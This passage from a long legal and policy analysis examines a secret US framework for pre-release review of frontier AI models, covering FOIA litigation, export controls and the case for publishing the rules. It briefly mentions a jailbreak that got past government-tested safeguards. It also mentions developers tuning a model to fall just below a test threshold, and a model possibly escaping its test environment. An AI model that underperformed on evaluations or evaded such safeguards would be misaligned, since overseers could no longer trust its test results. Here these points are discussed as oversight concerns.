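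AI companies could defend the secrecy themselves. Agencies normally have to notify a business before releasing information it submitted in confidence, and the business can sue to prevent the release. In *Argus Leader*, the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal after losing at trial, and a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. OpenAI or Anthropic could ask to join this case if a judge seemed likely to order the release of its customers' names.

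### The draft order of 24 May

ONCD listed only one record on legal authority, the seven-page draft executive order, which includes its discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel. ONCD withheld the draft under Exemption 5.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. A government agency can be the client, and Justice Department lawyers can be its counsel. The agency must have kept the advice among people who needed it for their work. The Washington appeals court has also said that, to be privileged, a lawyer's advice must rest on confidential information from the client. A general explanation of a public statute might therefore fall outside the privilege, but advice on whether that statute allows an unannounced plan would probably qualify.

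The discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel appears to be advice of that kind. Trump had not yet signed the order, and its terms were changing. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the White House cancelled an earlier signing at the last minute, after technology executives had assembled for it, "just weeks" before the final signing on 2 June. The draft dates from only nine days before the final signing, so it is more likely a rewrite than the abandoned version. In that case, the two offices may have been discussing powers quite close to those in the final order.

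Attorney-client privilege gives weaker protection to the text around the lawyers' discussion, because a proposed order is not itself legal advice. But the privilege for internal deliberation often covers drafts that were part of making a decision if the agency did not later adopt them.

In 1987 the Washington appeals court let the Air Force withhold a draft of its history of the Vietnam War, although the finished book was public, because readers could have compared the two and seen what the editors had changed. Similarly, a reader could compare the 24 May draft with the published order to see which proposals Trump's staff had dropped. The government can also claim the presidential communications privilege for the whole document if Trump or his immediate advisers received it while deciding what he should sign.

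The government has a strong claim because it has three privileges to choose from. Protect Democracy's main hope is that the draft contains a separate passage of fact or background, but seven pages of proposed text and legal discussion may include little worth releasing.

### When does legal advice become an agency's position?

An agency loses the protection for legal advice if it adopts the advice as its own position. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the Washington appeals court set a demanding standard for proving this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted an opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI in January 2010. The opinion covered when phone companies could voluntarily give the FBI customers' call records without the usual legal process. The Justice Department's inspector general had discussed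 it in a public report.

The group argued that such opinions are effectively law inside the executive branch, because agencies treat them as controlling. The court accepted that the opinion might tell the FBI what it could legally do. But the Office of Legal Counsel could not set the FBI's policy, and the FBI could choose not to use the authority the opinion described. Officials had mentioned the opinion to Congress and the inspector general, but the court did not think this amounted to adopting its reasoning, and the government kept the opinion secret.

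A requester can still win with better evidence that the government adopted the legal advice as its own. In 2005 the appeals court in New York ordered the release of an Office of Legal Counsel memo on whether state and local police could enforce immigration law. Attorney General John Ashcroft and his department had repeatedly cited the memo in public to justify a new policy. The court held that the government could not use the memo's authority to defend its policy and then withhold the memo as confidential advice. It rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege for the same reason.

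Officials have not publicly relied on legal advice in that way. The White House said that GOLD EAGLE uses existing authorities, but did not attribute this view to the Office of Legal Counsel or describe any legal reasoning. Saying that a programme is lawful does not reveal or adopt a lawyer's memo. When Trump signed the order, he adopted its text but not the lawyers' discussion of an earlier draft.

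*Ball v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (Chutkan, 2015) is another discouraging precedent for Protect Democracy. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, asked the Federal Reserve for two staff memos on its legal authority to make emergency loans in 2008 connected with the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Judge Tanya Chutkan, of the court now hearing Protect Democracy's case, let the Fed withhold both memos, even though it had already made the loans and the public had an obvious interest in knowing why the Fed thought they were legal.

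A later, final memo from the Treasury's lawyers on which statute authorises GOLD EAGLE could be harder to withhold. If officials cited such a memo as their basis for running GOLD EAGLE, Protect Democracy could argue that the Treasury had adopted it. The index lists no such memo, so Protect Democracy would first have to show that the agencies should have found one.

### Did the agencies search properly?

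An agency usually relies on a sworn declaration to prove that its search was reasonable. As Chutkan explained in Ball's case, the declaration can do this by giving the search terms and type of search, and stating that officials searched all the files likely to contain the records. The judge presumes good faith, and a requester cannot overcome that presumption by speculating that other documents exist.

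A requester has a stronger case with a specific lead. In 1999 the Washington appeals court ruled against the Coast Guard for not checking a federal records centre where a ship's logs had probably gone. Agencies must follow such clear leads, including any that appear during the search.

Some facts help Protect Democracy. In August, it asked for records identifying the authority "relied upon" for each programme. The draft order is older than both programmes, and a discussion of what a proposed order might say does not obviously answer that request. GOLD EAGLE also involves spending money and handling companies' confidential reports, which would normally raise questions for agency lawyers. The White House said that the clearinghouse would rely on existing authorities, so someone had presumably considered what they were.

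If the government relied on the lawyers' discussion in the draft, that discussion looks less like preliminary advice. Otherwise, the government has listed no record of the authority it did rely on. Either possibility is slightly awkward for the government, but that proves little, because ONCD may have just listed the closest match it found, and officials may never have written a later analysis.

The agencies may also have searched everywhere they had to and missed records held elsewhere. Chutkan rejected Ball's argument that the Federal Reserve's board in Washington should have searched the files of the New York Fed, a separate institution. Protect Democracy did not sue the Justice Department, so the government does not have to search the files of that department's Office of Legal Counsel in this case. It should still find any copy of an opinion that the office sent to ONCD or the Treasury.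 Protect Democracy asked the agencies to refer its request to any other body with relevant records, but FOIA does not generally require this.

The group also asked for text messages and work emails in officials' personal accounts. A 2016 ruling against OSTP, one of the defendants, makes that part of the request harder to ignore. OSTP had refused to search for work emails that its director kept in an account at a private research centre. The Washington appeals court held that an agency cannot avoid FOIA merely because its head keeps records in an outside account. There is no public evidence that officials discussed the framework in private accounts, so for now this is only an issue for the defendants to address in their declarations.

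OSTP released 132 pages in September, but Marcus found so much blacked out that an outsider cannot tell whether they discuss legal authority. Protect Democracy could also ask the government to explain those redactions and to say whether any of the pages belong in the category for which ONCD listed only the draft.

These points justify demanding a detailed declaration from each defendant, especially the Treasury. A judge would probably still accept a declaration that names the offices searched, including the legal offices, and gives sensible search terms. The challenge would be much stronger if the declaration were vague or left out the Treasury's lawyers. If Protect Democracy won, it would get a new search, but the government could then claim exemptions for any records found.

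When the Office of Legal Counsel reviews an executive order, it normally approves the order's "form and legality" in a short memo. In 2017 the office released its memo on Trump's first travel ban in response to FOIA requests. A similar memo probably exists for the AI order, although it may only summarise the order and approve it. The lawsuit doesn't cover that memo, but Protect Democracy could request it from the Justice Department without waiting for a ruling on the draft.

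## What law allows the review, and must its rules be published?

The government probably needs no new statute to test a model that a company hands over willingly. It would need legal authority to block a release by a company that refuses testing, and export-control law is a doubtful source of that authority when customers use the model over the internet. FOIA probably requires officials to publish at least the framework's procedures without waiting for a request, unless those procedures are properly classified. It is harder to show that officials had to consult the public first.

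### Testing by agreement

Trump named no statute in the order, as published in the Federal Register, and relied only on his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". That may be enough for a truly voluntary review, because a company is free to let outsiders examine its product, and officials can accept the offer if the work fits their agency's existing duties and budget.

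The Commerce Department has tested models on this basis since 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, now does this work. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, describes the framework as formalising what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had a programme that gave trusted cybersecurity defenders a model before its wide release.

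If a review relies on a company's agreement, the government can do only what the company allows, and the company could in principle pull out halfway through the 30 days. Each agency also needs legal authority for its own part of the work. That authority is easy to find for NIST, which Congress has told to develop ways of measuring and testing AI, and for the NSA, which protects military and intelligence systems. The Treasury's authority to help lead a review of models' hacking abilities is less obvious, though its responsibility for the financial sector's security might cover some of that work.

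### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks the agreement is voluntary in name only. He argued this in the center's August article and used the "de facto" licensing label again in the title of his October article for Lawfare. He says Trump has taken control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them, without explicit authority from Congress. He points to a report on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. No published rule required OpenAI to wait for approval.

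People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a technology think tank on the right, calls the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and complains that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a company must do to get approval. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), which the law firm wrote for its business clients, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and warns that developers that stay out face significant risk.

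Conner's claim about what a licensing system would require is well supported. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing models "would almost certainly require new legislation". The government does not claim otherwise, since Trump expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing in section 3(c), so the dispute is mostly about whether a developer that declines the review will suffer for it.

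The government's defenders can reply that companies have their own reasons to join. A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and officials may generally be friendlier to companies that help them. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) suggests that the leading developers also gain from a system in which they and the White House jointly decide who gets the best models. If so, smaller companies have good reason to object, but a judge would find it harder to conclude that the government had coerced the large ones.

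The best evidence for Conner's view is Lutnick's 26 June letter to Anthropic, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. While easing a mandatory control, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models". A promise made in those circumstances is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. The withheld framework's title also refers to "Covered Models", but "covered" is so common in legal drafting that the overlap may be a coincidence.

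Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to a president exercising this power without legal limits. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Any threat behind the framework comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the act to require licences for exports that could harm national security. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export".

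Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the June directive "plausible" but was unsure that it covered everything BIS had done. He is a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division. He wrote three days after the directive, before its text was public, so he considered several things that BIS might have been trying to control.

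| Possible target | Does export-control law reach it? | Who would lose access? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, most clearly | Anthropic's foreign employees, but not ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Arguably, if the answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users, for those answers, if the company can filter them |
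| Any use of the model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Rozenshtein pointed out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The bill's supporters evidently thought that BIS lacked this power, or at least might lack it.

He thought BIS might still justify a complete ban on foreign use as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That justification depends on disputed facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed only minor flaws.

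Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and it weakened the argument about dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The rule he cited covers only military-intelligence users in certain countries, not foreigners in general.

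The essay then argues that letting someone use Fable 5 does not "release" it. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because a person must receive something that reveals the technology. A Fable user gets answers without seeing the weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

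The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy much of what a model can do by training its own model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

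That is a good answer for foreigners inside the country but a less complete one for those abroad, because sending object code overseas can be an ordinary export. Even then, the government would have to explain what Anthropic had sent, since the model never left its servers.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for widely distributed software. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic can hardly claim to have published the software if Fable's users never received it.

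### What was new about the directive

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS's "is-informed" letters typically concern semiconductors or chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese buyers with possible links to weapons programmes. BIS had never used one to control access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the general control list, but Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they were rescinding that rule, saying it was bad for innovation.

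Lutnick also relied on a power over "emerging" technologies that, according to an expert Reuters consulted, the Commerce Department had never used before. Congress told the government to identify such technologies through a process that includes several agencies and public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed that process for Anthropic's models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

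The statute gives some support to Kessler's claim that the directive needed no interagency review, because it allows BIS to impose interim controls by informing a single company. But the statute provides those controls for technologies that the government has already identified through the full process, and no public record shows that it had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

BIS could have acted more narrowly by using its power to require a licence before an American company provides services that support foreign military intelligence, whether or not anything leaves the country. That would have addressed Lutnick's stated fear quite well, but it would not have covered a Canadian programmer. The president's emergency economic powers already support sanctions on some cloud services for Russia. Using those powers against Anthropic would have raised another problem, because Congress has forbidden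 their use to block "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

A developer could lose in court even with a good argument that BIS exceeded its authority. Congress exempted BIS's export-control work from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including those on judicial review. Legion LegalTech relied partly on that act, so the exemption would have been a serious obstacle had its case continued. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the export statute, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims that officials exceeded a statute to a "Hail Mary pass". Cremean (2026), in a Berkeley law journal, expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions.

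Judges' deference to the government has limits. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). She acknowledged that the government deserved deference on national security, but in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) she called the record behind its actions "slim". Her ruling did not concern export controls, but it shows that a developer punished for refusing a review might do better with a constitutional claim than with an argument about the meaning of "export".

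### Rules that agencies must publish unasked

FOIA mostly deals with requests for records, but it also requires agencies to publish some things without being asked. The APA requires them to consult the public before adopting certain rules.

| Duty | What it covers | What happens if the agency ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in the Federal Register (FOIA) | Procedures, substantive rules, and general policies that apply broadly | The agency cannot use the rule to harm someone who had no actual notice of it |
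| Post online (FOIA) | Other policies the agency has adopted, and staff instructions that affect the public | The agency cannot rely on the document against a private party who had no actual notice of it |
| Notice and comment (APA) | New rules that bind people | A court can set the rule aside |

The framework fits the first duty fairly well, even though it is voluntary. Agencies must publish "the nature and requirements of all formal and informal procedures available". A way for developers to ask whether their model is covered is an informal procedure, even if nobody has to use it. The voluntary label would help the government show that the framework is not a substantive rule, since substantive rules create binding rights or duties. It would not help much against a claim that the framework contains procedures or general policies.

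The government could argue that the framework resembles private agreements with a few companies more than a policy of general application. That is harder to believe because Trump told officials to design it for AI developers in general. The government could also say that it has not finally adopted the text, which would raise the same factual dispute as its claim under Exemption 5.

The government's strongest answer is that FOIA's exemptions apply to the duty to publish as well as to records requests. If officials properly classified the whole framework, they do not have to publish any of it. They could still publish a separate, unclassified description of how a developer should approach the government, which would satisfy much of the duty without revealing anything about tests or security.

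FOIA can protect people harmed by unpublished rules. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused welfare benefits to Ramon Ruiz, a Native American man in Arizona, because he lived 15 miles outside his reservation. The bureau relied on a restriction in an unpublished internal manual. The Supreme Court held that the bureau could not use the restriction against him.

This protection is harder to apply to a voluntary review. Ruiz wanted benefits that Congress had funded, whereas nobody has a legal right to become a trusted partner. A hospital rejected under secret criteria could argue that they harmed it, but the government would reply that the hospital had lost nothing it was owed. The developers at the August briefing face a different problem, because they arguably had actual notice of the terms. They might answer that reading a document once, without getting a copy,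 is not enough to follow it.

The protection would matter most if officials penalised a developer for ignoring a procedure it had never seen. BIS would then probably say it was acting under export-control law because of the model's dangers, and the developer would have to prove that the real reason was its failure to seek a review.

### Did officials have to consult the public?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment and respond to the main objections. General statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedures are exempt. A voluntary framework would usually be exempt on one of those grounds, so the government starts with an advantage.

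The best precedent against it is a 1999 case about workplace inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration told employers with high injury rates that it would inspect them unless they joined a "cooperative" programme. Those that joined had to adopt safety measures beyond what the law required, and in return were much less likely to be inspected. The US Chamber of Commerce sued. The federal appeals court in Washington called the programme's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures" and ruled that the agency should have consulted the public.

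Conner's argument about the framework is very similar. One important difference is that the safety agency had written the threat into the programme, so the judges could read it. BIS is not one of the agencies that Trump put in charge of the framework, and no account of the text mentions export controls. Kessler's warning to developers that ignore the process helps connect BIS to the framework, but one official's testimony is weaker evidence than a written policy. The text matters legally as well as politically, partly because the comparison would be much stronger if the seven pages mention consequences for staying out, or treat taking part as a reason not to send a developer a BIS letter.

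One of the government's two further defences is that the framework comes from the president. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA, so Trump did not need to consult anyone before signing the order. But he told three departments to design the framework, and departments are agencies. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington let businesses challenge Labor Department regulations even though the regulations carried out an order by President Clinton. Some district judges have given officials more protection from such challenges when they exercise a power that belongs to the president personally. The government could argue this here, but it would have to identify the power.

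The other defence is an exemption for rules involving a "military or foreign affairs function". The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its work on the classified benchmark could well qualify. It is less clear that the exemption covers the terms on which American companies share their products with civilian officials. In 2020 a judge on the Washington district court refused to apply the exemption's foreign-affairs part to an asylum rule, although the government said the rule was helping it negotiate with Mexico. He required the rule to have a clear and direct connection to the conduct of international relations.

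The administration defines foreign affairs much more broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio formally declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. That would plainly include export controls, which are already exempt, and might include a rule in the framework against sharing models with foreign governments. The declaration does not bind judges, and neither it nor the exemption removes the separate duties to publish under FOIA.

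### Who could sue?

Trump wrote in the order that it creates no enforceable rights, but that disclaimer would not block these claims, because they rest on statutes. A challenger would still need a concrete injury that a court could fix. An APA claim also requires a final decision with legal consequences, and the government would argue that a voluntary framework has none.

A developer that had to delay a model would have the clearest injury, so it would be best placed to challenge the government's authority in court. But such developers are among the least likely to sue, because they would also have the most to lose. HSF Kramer advises companies to consider cooperation, which may bring faster and better results than litigation, and Anthropic's experience in June supports that advice.

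A software company or bank that did not get early access might be more willing to sue. Courts in Washington often accept that a business is injured when an agency unlawfully gives its competitor an advantage. But the company would have to know that its competitor was a trusted partner, and the government is withholding the partners' names. A customer like Legion could sue over another sudden shutdown, though it would have trouble challenging the framework itself if its supplier had chosen to take part.

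Protect Democracy has no product that the review could delay, so it would struggle to bring a claim about notice and comment. It could more easily sue under FOIA's requirement that agencies post policies online. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a requester can enforce that requirement, but that a judge can only order the agency to give the records to the requester, not to publish them. Federal appeals courts in San Francisco and New York have since disagreed with that limit. A 1996 ruling from the Washington court similarly prevents judges from using FOIA to order publication in the Federal Register.

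These limits would make little practical difference if Protect Democracy obtained the framework, because the group could post it online. FOIA also requires an agency to post a released record online once it has received three requests for it or expects more requests. Given the interest in the framework, the agencies would probably have to publish whatever they gave to the group.

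## Should the rules be public?

Whatever FOIA requires, the government has a good reason to keep its tests secret but only a weak reason to withhold most of the rest. A developer or a foreign spy could misuse the exact questions officials put to a model, or the score that triggers a review. A page explaining how to apply, how officials choose trusted partners or which statute they rely on would be much harder to misuse. Whether to publish the partners' names is less clear, because the names would help both attackers and people checking for favouritism.

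### The case for secrecy

No official has publicly made a full case for keeping the framework secret. In August, Forlini could not tell whether the White House was worried about national security, did not want outside experts' comments, or had some other reason. Since then, officials have added only ONCD's brief claim of "grave damage", though they could make a much fuller case.

Published tests are easy to game. A developer that knows the passing score on a set of hacking exercises could train its model to fall just short, then restore the ability in an update. Test questions that reach the internet also end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. Britain's AI Security Institute gave a similar reason in 2024 for keeping the details of its test methods confidential.

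A full list of tests would also show a hostile government which attacks American officials fear and which they have not thought to check for. A list of trusted partners could help thieves find the organisation with the weakest security.

The argument for secrecy that best fits a voluntary review is that companies would otherwise share less. A developer that hands over an unreleased model reveals the model's weaknesses, its own launch plans and some of its customers. If it expected those details to become public, it might not take part, and officials would learn about a dangerous model at the same time as everyone else.

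Finally, officials may want to be free to change the rules. Models improve within months, and people can sue over a published rule or complain when officials depart from it.

These arguments mostly justify withholding the tests and what companies submit, and give little reason to withhold the instructions. Only developers could game a threshold, and officials have already briefed the largest of them, so hiding the framework from reporters and professors does not prevent gaming. Publishing results also doesn't necessarily scare companies off. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published findings from their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both companies kept working with them. The wish for flexibility was a fair reason to wait a few weeks in August, but a weaker one by December, since the government could publish an interim version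 and revise it later, as NIST often does with its guidance.

### The case for disclosure

Officials are deciding who gets a valuable product before their competitors do. No public evidence shows that they have favoured donors or friends, but outsiders can't check without both the selection criteria and the partners' names, because the criteria alone wouldn't show whether officials had followed them. An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could compare the two in private, which would protect the partners. This may not reassure critics, because Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

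Secrecy may also hurt newcomers, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The large developers at the August briefing know roughly what officials want. Few start-ups are close to building a covered frontier model, so the immediate harm to rival developers is probably small. The harm may be greater for businesses that build products on other companies' models, like those whose founders and investors gave declarations for Protect Democracy.

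Outside researchers could look for gaps in the review if they knew what it covered. The June dispute shows why that might help, since Amazon's researchers got around safeguards that two governments had already tested. Those researchers needed access to the model rather than the government's rules, but an expert who could read the rules might notice, for example, that nobody was checking whether a model would break out of its test environment.

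Legislators have a similar problem. In early August five Democratic senators asked the administration nine sets of questions, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reprints. They wanted to know:

- what standards officials use to restrict a model, and under what law;
- whether independent experts can help with the benchmarking;
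- how a company can respond to the evidence or appeal;
- how officials record changes to a model that they request informally, including under threat of export controls.

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would be sensible for the framework.

They also argued that secrecy helps China, because customers who cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June directive, but share prices move for many reasons. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused to help. Publishing the framework would not have fixed that problem, which came from the models' safeguards.

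Still, the general worry is reasonable, and some specialists in competition with China share it. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and called the decision "baffling". Publishing the rules would make American policy only somewhat more predictable, though, because BIS could still use its separate export powers without warning.

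### The coalition letter and the companies

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the request. Most signatories are consumer, civil rights or open-government groups, many of them left-leaning. But Americans for Prosperity, founded by the conservative Koch brothers, and the free-market R Street Institute also signed.

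The groups made a fairly moderate request. In the letter, ARI (2026) and the others accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They wanted the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" of the review, and asked the administration to develop it transparently. Unlike Protect Democracy, they did not ask for the trusted partners' names. Asking for "operational details" might go too far if that includes how officials store and guard a model.

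They sent copies to Lutnick, Cairncross, Kratsios and the leaders of both parties in Congress. No reply from the White House has been reported. An official did comment to Axios that day, but was responding to a different story, about what the framework left out.

Less than three weeks later, Trump published a different voluntary agreement with AI companies. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, he signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and posted it on his social network, Truth Social, signatures included. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have:

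- internal controls on what their models can do, including hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a board committee that oversees all of this.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its message to companies as "police yourselves".

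The public safety commitment that large developers signed was easier to publish than the framework, because it covers the companies' own controls and reveals nothing about how the government tests a model. But since those companies were willing to sign it, it would be odd if they refused to take part in a review merely because its rules were public.

The developers have said little in public about whether the framework should be released. Anthropic and OpenAI called for a regular review process in June, before the framework was written. The complaints since August have come mostly from anonymous sources. A company might keep quiet to avoid annoying the officials who review its models, or because it benefits from knowing more than its competitors. Either motive would make the companies' silence poor evidence that secrecy is necessary.

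### Which parts could the government publish?

The White House has faced a similar choice before, over whether to publish its procedure for handling flaws in commercial software. When the government discovers a flaw, it must decide whether to warn the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials kept most of the procedure secret for years, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation used a FOIA lawsuit to obtain a redacted version. In November 2017, during Trump's first term, the White House published a new charter for the procedure. The charter names the agencies that take part, including the NSA, and lists the factors they weigh, but decisions about particular flaws are still secret.

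The same approach would work for most of the framework. The table covers information that may not be in the seven pages but that the government could publish with them.

| Information | Sensible treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Publish | It reveals nothing about a model or a test |
| Whom to contact, deadlines and any appeal | Publish | Companies need this to take part |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Publish, except for background checks | Auditors and rejected organisations could check decisions against them |
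| Which models officials reviewed, and for how long | Publish once the model is on sale | Before then, it could reveal a company's launch plans |
| Trusted partners' names | Publish after a delay, with exceptions | The risk of attack falls with time, but the public interest lasts |
| Kind of ability that triggers a review | Publish in words | Developers already publish similar descriptions |
| Exact score that triggers a review | Withhold | Developers could aim just below it |
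| Test questions | Withhold | They could end up in training data or guide an attacker |

The government could describe its threshold in general terms without revealing any of its tests. Officials might object that even a general description would reveal the threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety policies describing the abilities that would make them tighten their own safeguards. OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

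The partners' names could be published after a delay, a compromise Congress has already tried in banking. In 2010, while Bloomberg was fighting the Federal Reserve in court over the names of emergency borrowers, Congress required the Fed to wait about two years and then publish the names of banks that use its regular lending window. The delay protects a bank that needs money today but lets the public see later whom the Fed helped.

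Two years is a long time in AI, so the government could instead name the partners a few months after a model goes on general sale, or on a fixed date for a restricted model like Mythos 5. It could let small utilities ask for a longer delay.

### What the European Union and Britain publish

The European Union publishes its rules and keeps companies' submissions confidential. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the highest-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can work out in advance whether its model will cross that threshold. The threshold is also easy to game, since a company that trains more efficiently can build a very capable model below it. The European Commission can therefore add a model to the category if it falls below the threshold but is just as capable. Washington could likewise publish a simple test and keep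 the power to make exceptions.

A published code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Outside experts wrote it, publishing several drafts and taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each high-risk model before they put it on the market. The office must protect trade secrets in those reports, but the companies promise to publish summaries where needed to manage the risks. The law also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the highest-risk category.

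Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies provide voluntarily, which makes it a closer match for the American review. The institute publishes selected results and reports on broad trends, along with Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests. In its first set of results, released in May 2024, it replaced the models' names with colours, but many of its later reports name the models.

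| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the review | Secret | Public | General approach public |
| Threshold for a review | Reportedly classified | Public, with exceptions | None in law |
| Results | Not published under the framework | Companies publish some summaries | Some published |
| Who gets early access | Secret | Officials do not choose | Officials do not choose |

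Part of the difference is that neither the AI Office nor the British institute decides which banks and hospitals get a model first (last row), so they have fewer decisions to justify. This gives Washington a reason to publish more about its process than they do.

The United States has sometimes been more open. In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone could download the models. The evaluation showed that officials can discuss a model's hacking abilities in public without releasing all their test questions.

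California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report on new models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors, argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond California. The law doesn't apply to federal agencies, so Californians can read Anthropic's account of how it tests Claude but not the federal government's account of its own tests of the model.

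### What can the new Congress do?

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which could matter more than any ruling in Protect Democracy's case. FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, so ONCD's objections on 30 October would not be enough to refuse a committee's request. The president could still claim executive privilege, a constitutional power to keep some advice confidential.

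Until now, the members of Congress asking about the rules have been in the minority. The five senators could not enforce their 30-day deadline, and two Democratic senators were still asking about the framework in October. A committee chair can usually issue a subpoena, call officials to testify in public and ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to investigate. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI.

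The Senate Intelligence Committee can also read classified documents, so classification would be little obstacle there. Mark Warner of Virginia is its senior Democrat and the likely next chair. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes him as a leading voice on AI and national security who made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

But a president can resist for a long time before losing. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Legislators can get faster results by making an agency's funding depend on its cooperation, or by using the annual defence bill to require that the rules be published. Trump could veto such a bill, but it would be awkward to block the whole defence budget to keep seven pages secret.

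Private briefings would leave the public no better informed. Senators who read a classified framework could judge whether the criteria were fair, but couldn't tell a rejected hospital what they had read.

### Warner's Secure AI Development Act

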